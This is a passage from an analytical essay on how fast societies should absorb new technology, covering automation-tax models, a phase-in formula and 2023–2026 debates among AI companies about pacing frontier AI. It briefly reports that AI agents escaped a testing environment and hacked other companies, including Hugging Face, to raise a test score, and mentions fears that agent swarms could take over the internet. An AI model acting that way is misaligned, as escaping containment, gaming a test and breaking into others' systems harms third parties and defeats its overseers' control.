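Lehr and Restrepo built a model to find out whether a government should slow down a new technology that will eventually make everyone better off but will first leave some workers worse off for years. In the model, the economy is a set of islands, each standing for a kind of job. Machines arrive that can do the work on some islands. If a machine does for $80 what a worker used to do for $100, the wage on that island falls to $80, because no employer will pay more. Each year a share of the workers there manage to move to an island without machines, where wages are rising. The rest earn the lower wage until they can move too.

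A 10 per cent tax on the machines raises their cost to $88, and the wage rises with it. This helps the workers who are stuck, without anyone having to identify them. As more of them leave, the tax does less good, so the government should lower it, eventually to zero.

How long adjustment takes depends on how quickly people can leave the affected jobs. Lehr and Restrepo inferred from American wage records that only about 2.7 per cent of workers a year moved out of routine jobs that machines had taken over, and 1.8 per cent out of jobs lost to Chinese imports. At those rates, and ignoring retirement, half the workers would still be stuck after 26 and 39 years respectively. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the United States should have taxed automation and Chinese imports at roughly 5 to 10 per cent for the first decade and then phased the taxes out. If workers can save, the best tax starts high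 enough to keep the change out almost completely for four or five years, which has the same effect as announcing the change and giving people time to prepare.

The benefits are fairly modest. For Chinese imports, the best tax would have reduced the losses of the 16 displaced workers in every thousand by 1 to 3 percentage points, and would have cost each of the other 984 between 0.01 and 0.05 points. The total gains and losses roughly cancel out. The case for the tax therefore depends on a percentage point of income mattering more to someone who has just lost a large part of their income. This is surely true, but the right tax depends on how much more it matters.

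Lehr and Restrepo also found that Americans would have been slightly worse off overall if automation and Chinese industry had improved at half the speed, even with no taxes in place. A small tax discourages only uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money that the government can give back, whereas slower invention makes every use more expensive and raises no money. On this view, a benefactor should discover things as fast as possible but be more careful about how quickly people have to adapt to them.

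### When a loan would be enough

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar recommendation without assuming that the government cares about inequality. In their model, a worker who loses her job to a machine expects to earn more once she has retrained and changed occupation. She would like to borrow against those future wages to get through the next few years, but banks won't lend her enough. The company that bought the machine weighs its costs and profits at the market interest rate and ignores that it has cut her income when she needs it most. Companies therefore automate faster than is efficient.

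The argument requires that displaced workers can neither change occupation immediately nor borrow freely. Workers who could change occupation immediately would have no gap in income to borrow for, and the gap would matter less to workers who could borrow freely, because they could spread its cost over their whole lives. The argument is also weaker for people with savings. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than a supermarket cashier can.

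In the main calculation of *Inefficient Automation*, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without government action and in 22 years under the best policy. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers whose jobs are automated gain 0.80 per cent, other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 per cent. The size of this small gain is uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) put it at 4 per cent.

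In both models, a government that could pay the right people the right amounts would have no reason to slow anything down. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that paying each displaced worker about $20,000 would help them as much as the tax does. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for people displaced by trade. It's also hard to know who lost a job to a machine rather than for some other reason, and the taxes that fund compensation do harm of their own.

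A sufficiently well-informed and wealthy benefactor might not face these practical obstacles. It could let the technology arrive at full speed and send each displaced worker a cheque, or just a loan. On the welfare reading of help, the economic case for going slowly is therefore strongest when the benefactor lacks information or money. On the agency reading, the cheque matters less, because a welder who gets full pay for a job that no longer exists has still lost the work he knew how to do.

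### A formula for the best pace

A much simpler model, made up here for illustration, shows what the choice of pace involves. Suppose a reform has size X and a government phases it in evenly over T years, so people have to absorb X/T of it each year. Let the cost of adjusting be c(X/T)² a year, where c measures how hard people find it to adapt. Over T years, that comes to cX²/T. When the reform is complete it brings a benefit of B a year. If the benefit grows in step with the reform, people miss half of it on average during the T years, which is a delay cost of BT/2. The total loss is then

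cX²/T + BT/2

A longer phase-in lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = X√(2c/B)

Take a reform of size 10, with c = 2 and B = 4. The best phase-in is ten years.

| Years | Cost of adjusting | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 202 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 5 | 80 | 85 |

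A government that takes half or twice the ideal time loses only a quarter more than it has to, so a rough idea of how fast people can adapt may be good enough. But if the ideal time is ten years, a government that does everything in one year, or takes a century, loses five times as much as it has to.

Because of the square root, the best pace rises more slowly than the benefit. If B were 100 times as large, the best phase-in would shrink from ten years to one. For the ageing cure, B is very large because it includes the lives lost to delay, so the best phase-in is short. Helping people adapt also shortens it. Advance notice, retraining and compensation all lower c, and cutting c to a quarter halves the best phase-in.

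The formula treats the public as a single person who both suffers the harms and receives the benefits. In the American factory towns, the people who were harmed were not the ones who benefited. Under the formula, a ten-year wait would also be acceptable for someone with nine years to live, if other people gained enough from it.

### Two good reforms in one year

In the same model, changes that are good one at a time can do harm together. For example, two reforms might each have a size of 1 and a benefit of 10. Absorbing one of them in a year subtracts 6, so either is worth doing alone, with a net gain of 4. A minister who looked at them separately would approve both and expect a gain of 8.

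If both reforms happen in the same year, people have twice as much to absorb. Since the cost rises with the square of the speed, it is four times 6, or 24. The reforms are worth 20 together, so the country loses 4. If the country delays the second reform by a year, the two cost 12 to absorb and the delay costs 1, so the country gains 7.

The overnight cure for ageing had the same problem. Whether a change counts as help can therefore depend on what else people have to deal with that year.

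The result depends on the assumption that cost rises faster than speed, though it need not rise as the square. If cost rose only in proportion to speed, the two reforms would cost 12 together, and doing both at once would gain 8. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever doing both at once would cost more than 13, so slight overload is enough to justify spacing the reforms out. Doing both at once causes net harm only if it costs more than 20, which is over three times the cost of a single reform.

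There isn't much direct evidence about how steeply harm rises with the speed of change. Azarova and her colleagues left out towns that privatised at a medium speed, and comparing only two speeds can't show whether harm rises faster than speed. Lehr and Restrepo suggest that retraining very many people at once may work less well, but they didn't include this in their estimates. It seems plausible, since a town has only so many training places and so many employers who are hiring. Hardship can also rise faster than speed even when people aren't competing for training or jobs. A family that loses a tenth of its income may cancel a holiday, while one that loses half may lose its home.

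### When half a reform is worse than none

The assumption sometimes fails badly. When the Soviet system was breaking up, some prices were still fixed while others were free, so a manager with the right connections could buy oil at the state price and sell it abroad for many times as much. Factories that were supposed to get the oil did not get enough. Neither full state control nor a free market would have offered quite this opportunity, and people had longer to exploit it with each year that the reform stayed half-finished. Economists who favoured "shock therapy", or very fast reform, often argued from cases like this, and Mead had argued similarly for wholesale change in a village.

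The formula can allow for this. Suppose the mismatch between old and new rules adds a cost of 6 a year until the reform is finished. The best phase-in in the earlier example then drops from ten years to five. If the mismatch is severe enough, or if adjusting costs the same at any speed, the best plan is to prepare for as long as necessary and then change everything in a day.

A slow reform may also never finish. In 1990, Colombia's government planned to reduce its tariffs gradually, but officials worried that companies wouldn't take a gradual reform seriously and that a change in the political climate would stop it. Instead, average tariffs, including surcharges and other barriers, fell by 45 percentage points in two years. Lehr and Restrepo think this was much too fast. Their own schedule also begins with a large cut, but it leaves some extra protection in place for decades. They estimate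 that Colombia's pace would have been right only if displaced workers could change industries at a rate of 20 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about 3 per cent.

Their schedule assumes that the government will keep to it, which the Colombian officials doubted. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a new government will cancel the rest of a reform, a ten-year programme has about a 60 per cent chance of reaching the end. A government that expects to lose the next election therefore has a reason to hurry that is unrelated to how fast people can adapt, but a benefactor who will still be in charge in thirty years can't justify hurrying on that ground.

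## 2023 to 2026: AI developers and their critics on giving society time to adapt

The economists' models leave the pace of change to governments, but the companies that build AI also influence it by deciding what to release and when. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained its approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than people. The company planned to release increasingly powerful systems before AGI, because it thought a gradual transition was better than a sudden one.

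OpenAI's reasoning was partly about keeping AI under control, since a developer that releases weak systems first can learn from its mistakes while they are still small. OpenAI also wanted to give people and governments time to see what was happening, try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulations. It suggested that AI developers might have to slow down together at critical moments to let society adapt, whether or not they needed the time to make AI safe. That suggestion is close to a pacing constraint, since it would apply even to an AI that was perfectly under control.

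Releasing AI in steps doesn't necessarily slow it down. If a school system needs three years to redesign its exams and a new model comes out every six months, it will be six models behind when it finishes. The steps help people adapt only if the gaps between them are long enough. Early releases may even shorten the gaps by showing rivals and investors what is possible.

OpenAI later decided that some of its early caution had been excessive. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company cited GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019, and said it had withheld the model because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. He said that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already a gradual approach, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what they knew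 at the time.

### Expecting people to adapt

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was fairly relaxed about adjustment in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford. He also thought people would find new things to do and to want, as they had after the Industrial Revolution. The social contract would change gradually, but over a few decades the changes would add up to something large.

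History supports his claim if "people" means whole populations, but less so if it means individuals, such as the former factory workers in American towns exposed to Chinese imports.

Money also replaces only part of what a job provides. Sterri points out in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that people who lose their work also lose whatever meaning, mastery, belonging and status they got from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more basic complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

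### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". He didn't think intelligence could speed up everything, because experiments, clinical trials and changes in people's habits take time. But he thought people might live twice as long, to about 150. That would cause pension funds much the same trouble as an overnight cure for ageing, though they would have a few years to prepare.

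*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was mostly about the end state, which Amodei later described as the dream of a civilisation that had already "made it through to adulthood". His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), covered the dangers of getting there. He wrote that it was deeply unclear whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power people were about to receive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

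In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrated the mismatch by asking readers to imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis about 31 hours. The speed would make no difference if people also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, but human institutions can't speed up like that. At the same rate, a government would face forty years of change in a four-year term, and a child would live through 130 years of change between starting school at five and leaving at eighteen.

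MacAskill and Moorhouse considered the reply that most of these problems can wait, because people can ask superintelligent AI to solve them if it does what they want, and the problems hardly matter if it doesn't. They accepted this for some problems but not all, because people may have to make some decisions, such as who controls the AI, before it can help. On the agency reading of help, the reply is also open to the objection raised against the benefactor who rewrites every pension rule in a single night.

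### The letter and the essay

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society enough time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

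"Harden" is a computer security term that covers less than "adapt". A hospital has hardened when hackers can't get into its records, but its radiologists may still have no idea what their job will be in three years.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an international effort to develop these tools, both technical and political. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their premise that companies might be close to automating AI research and that nobody could say how much faster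 AI would then improve. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

OpenAI gave both reasons for slowing down in *Built for broad benefit*, its 2026 plan. It wanted the world to be able to slow the most advanced AI when necessary, so that safety and society's resilience could keep pace. The same plan includes building an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI thought AI might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The company therefore wanted a way to slow AI development while it worked to speed it up. The two aims are compatible if it needs the automated researcher to make AI safe, as it believes, but pursuing both does little for anyone who needs time to adjust.

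On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that each company first let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and finally their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

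Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote that trying to make AI safe in 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the uses he saw for more time by 2026, which were running companies' operations better, aligning models with what people want, understanding how the models work inside, and testing them. All of this is work for AI companies. Amodei added that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public debate was "surely a good" thing, but his main reason for slowing down was control.

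The two reasons call for very different amounts of time. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That may be plenty for a research team, but it is very little for someone whose occupation is disappearing. Lehr and Restrepo estimated how quickly American workers left routine jobs that machines had taken over, and at that rate about one worker in twenty would move in two extra years. If the reason for slowing down is to give people time to adjust, either the companies' proposals are far too modest or society needs some other way to help people adapt.

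In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In December, Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. He also reported that the evaluators were not getting all the access the companies had promised.

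### Replies from those against slowing down

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes his reason, that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate.

If America slows down and China does not, the same changes may reach Americans almost as soon, leaving them hardly any extra time to adjust, and their government will have less influence over those changes. How much this matters depends on how far behind China is. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought it was too far behind for pacing to threaten the American lead. He also reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That makes an agreement look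 difficult, at least on Amodei's terms.

David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to stop pretending they needed permission. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took a similar view. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg argued that companies have good reasons to do this by themselves, because customers won't use an agent that ignores their instructions and companies are liable for harm.

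Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, said that safety was fundamentally a matter of engineering and that this reduced the need for a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes his remarks and Zuckerberg's agreement with them.

These replies are reasonable answers to concerns about control, but they have almost no bearing on whether people can adjust. One company can make its own model safer by holding it back for six months, but people have to adapt to everything that all the companies release. If one company out of five waits, they still have to cope with changes from the other four. Market pressure doesn't solve this either, because the people whose jobs are affected have no part in the sale. Customers may refuse to buy an agent that disobeys them, but they want an obedient one that does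 a bookkeeper's job.

Slowing down for people's sake would therefore take coordination, which is hard to achieve. When Meta's new models caught up with the leaders in October, Forlini (2026) questioned in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* whether pacing had ever been realistic, since a coordinated effort fails if one party doesn't comply.

Coordination could also mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford to comply with rules more easily than new ones can. It adds that the fears about GPT-2 did not come true, and that Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time. One false alarm is weak evidence about a far more capable technology, but the point about large firms is good, and some people on the other side of the argument are just as suspicious. Karpf (2026),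 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes things worse. He also notes that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) suggests giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. This is the only one of these proposals designed for the agency reading of help. If the people who have to live with a change choose its speed, even a fast change is partly their own doing. But most of the world's eight billion people would still have no personal say, and the assembly might choose a pace that suits its average member but is too fast for the people who adapt most slowly. It would also have to decide how many deaths to accept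 in exchange for a delay.

### How long a patient should wait

Bostrom put the case for speed in its most careful form in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. He considered only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. On average they have roughly 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Compared with never having superintelligence, a launch today makes people's lives longer on average if

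(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

People could also wait for a safer launch. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a one-year wait. Waiting therefore makes sense only while another year lowers the risk of disaster by at least about that much. The table applies a simplified version of Bostrom's model to a launch that would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it happened today.

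| How much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4 years | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 20 months | 1 per cent |

There is little point in waiting for safety research if it is very slow, and the wait is short if it is very fast. Bostrom's calculations follow this pattern, and the best delay in them is usually under ten years. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

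This pause is for making the system safe. The model has no separate term for whether people can cope afterwards, but one is easy to add. Suppose the launch is certain to be safe, but the first ten years after it are so chaotic that nobody gets anything out of them, and a long enough delay would prevent the chaos. If every year of life counts the same, almost any transition seems tolerable compared with 1,400 years of life. It would be worth waiting only about three and a half months to prevent the chaos, because people lose an average of about 34 years of life for each year of delay.

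That result changes if people care less about the distant future than the near future, as they usually do. Bostrom allows for this in some versions by making each year count 3 per cent less than the one before, and avoiding the ten bad years would then justify waiting up to 16 years. The case for rushing people through a bad transition therefore depends heavily on how much they care today about centuries they can hardly imagine, which Paul thought nobody could judge in advance.

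Bostrom also points out that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want it sooner than people who are comfortable. This complicates the case for slowing down so that society can adjust. A well-paid lawyer of 35 has a career to protect and can wait decades, while a man with motor neurone disease has no career to protect and cannot wait that long. If the lawyer's profession has more influence on the pace than the man's patient group, the delay may serve her needs more than society's.

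One reader objected that people also want to live in a world they understand, which a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and described his approach as one part of a fuller view. He also cautioned that he had left out other important factors, including the effect on humanity's chances of survival, which dominated his earlier argument about astronomical waste. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's argument accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent.

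### How people are coping so far

Some of the best evidence on how AI is affecting workers comes from a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records for millions of Americans to compare jobs in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with jobs in which it can do little. They compared jobs within firms so that they would not mistake a company's general troubles for an effect of AI. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same jobs mostly saw no such fall. In an August 2026 update, the economists put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent, but still found no widespread displacement.

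Payroll records can't show why an employer didn't hire someone, and technology companies had recruited unusually heavily just before the decline began. If AI is the cause, though, the pattern is nearly the opposite of what happened in the factory towns, where young adults took the new jobs and older workers were stuck. Young people should find it easier to switch to other work, but they have few savings to live on while they do. Help designed for displaced workers may not reach them either, because people who were never hired can't show that they lost a job to AI.

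Most firms have been slow to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months, according to figures published by August 2026. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI, though new technologies often spread faster once they are common. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI also called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense".

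People's surroundings are changing much more slowly than the best models are, which is good news for anyone worried about adjustment. Firms have to rewrite their procedures and retrain their staff before a new model makes much difference, so adoption is gradual even without a law to slow it. This also slightly weakens the case for speed. If hospitals need ten years to start using a new tool, inventing it a year earlier may save fewer lives than the daily death toll suggests.

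However, slow adoption protects people only from changes that depend on adoption. A firm that never buys an AI system can still lose its customers to one that did, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being installed there. The benefits of AI may therefore be delayed until the slowest institutions adopt it, while some of the harms arrive as soon as the technology can cause them.
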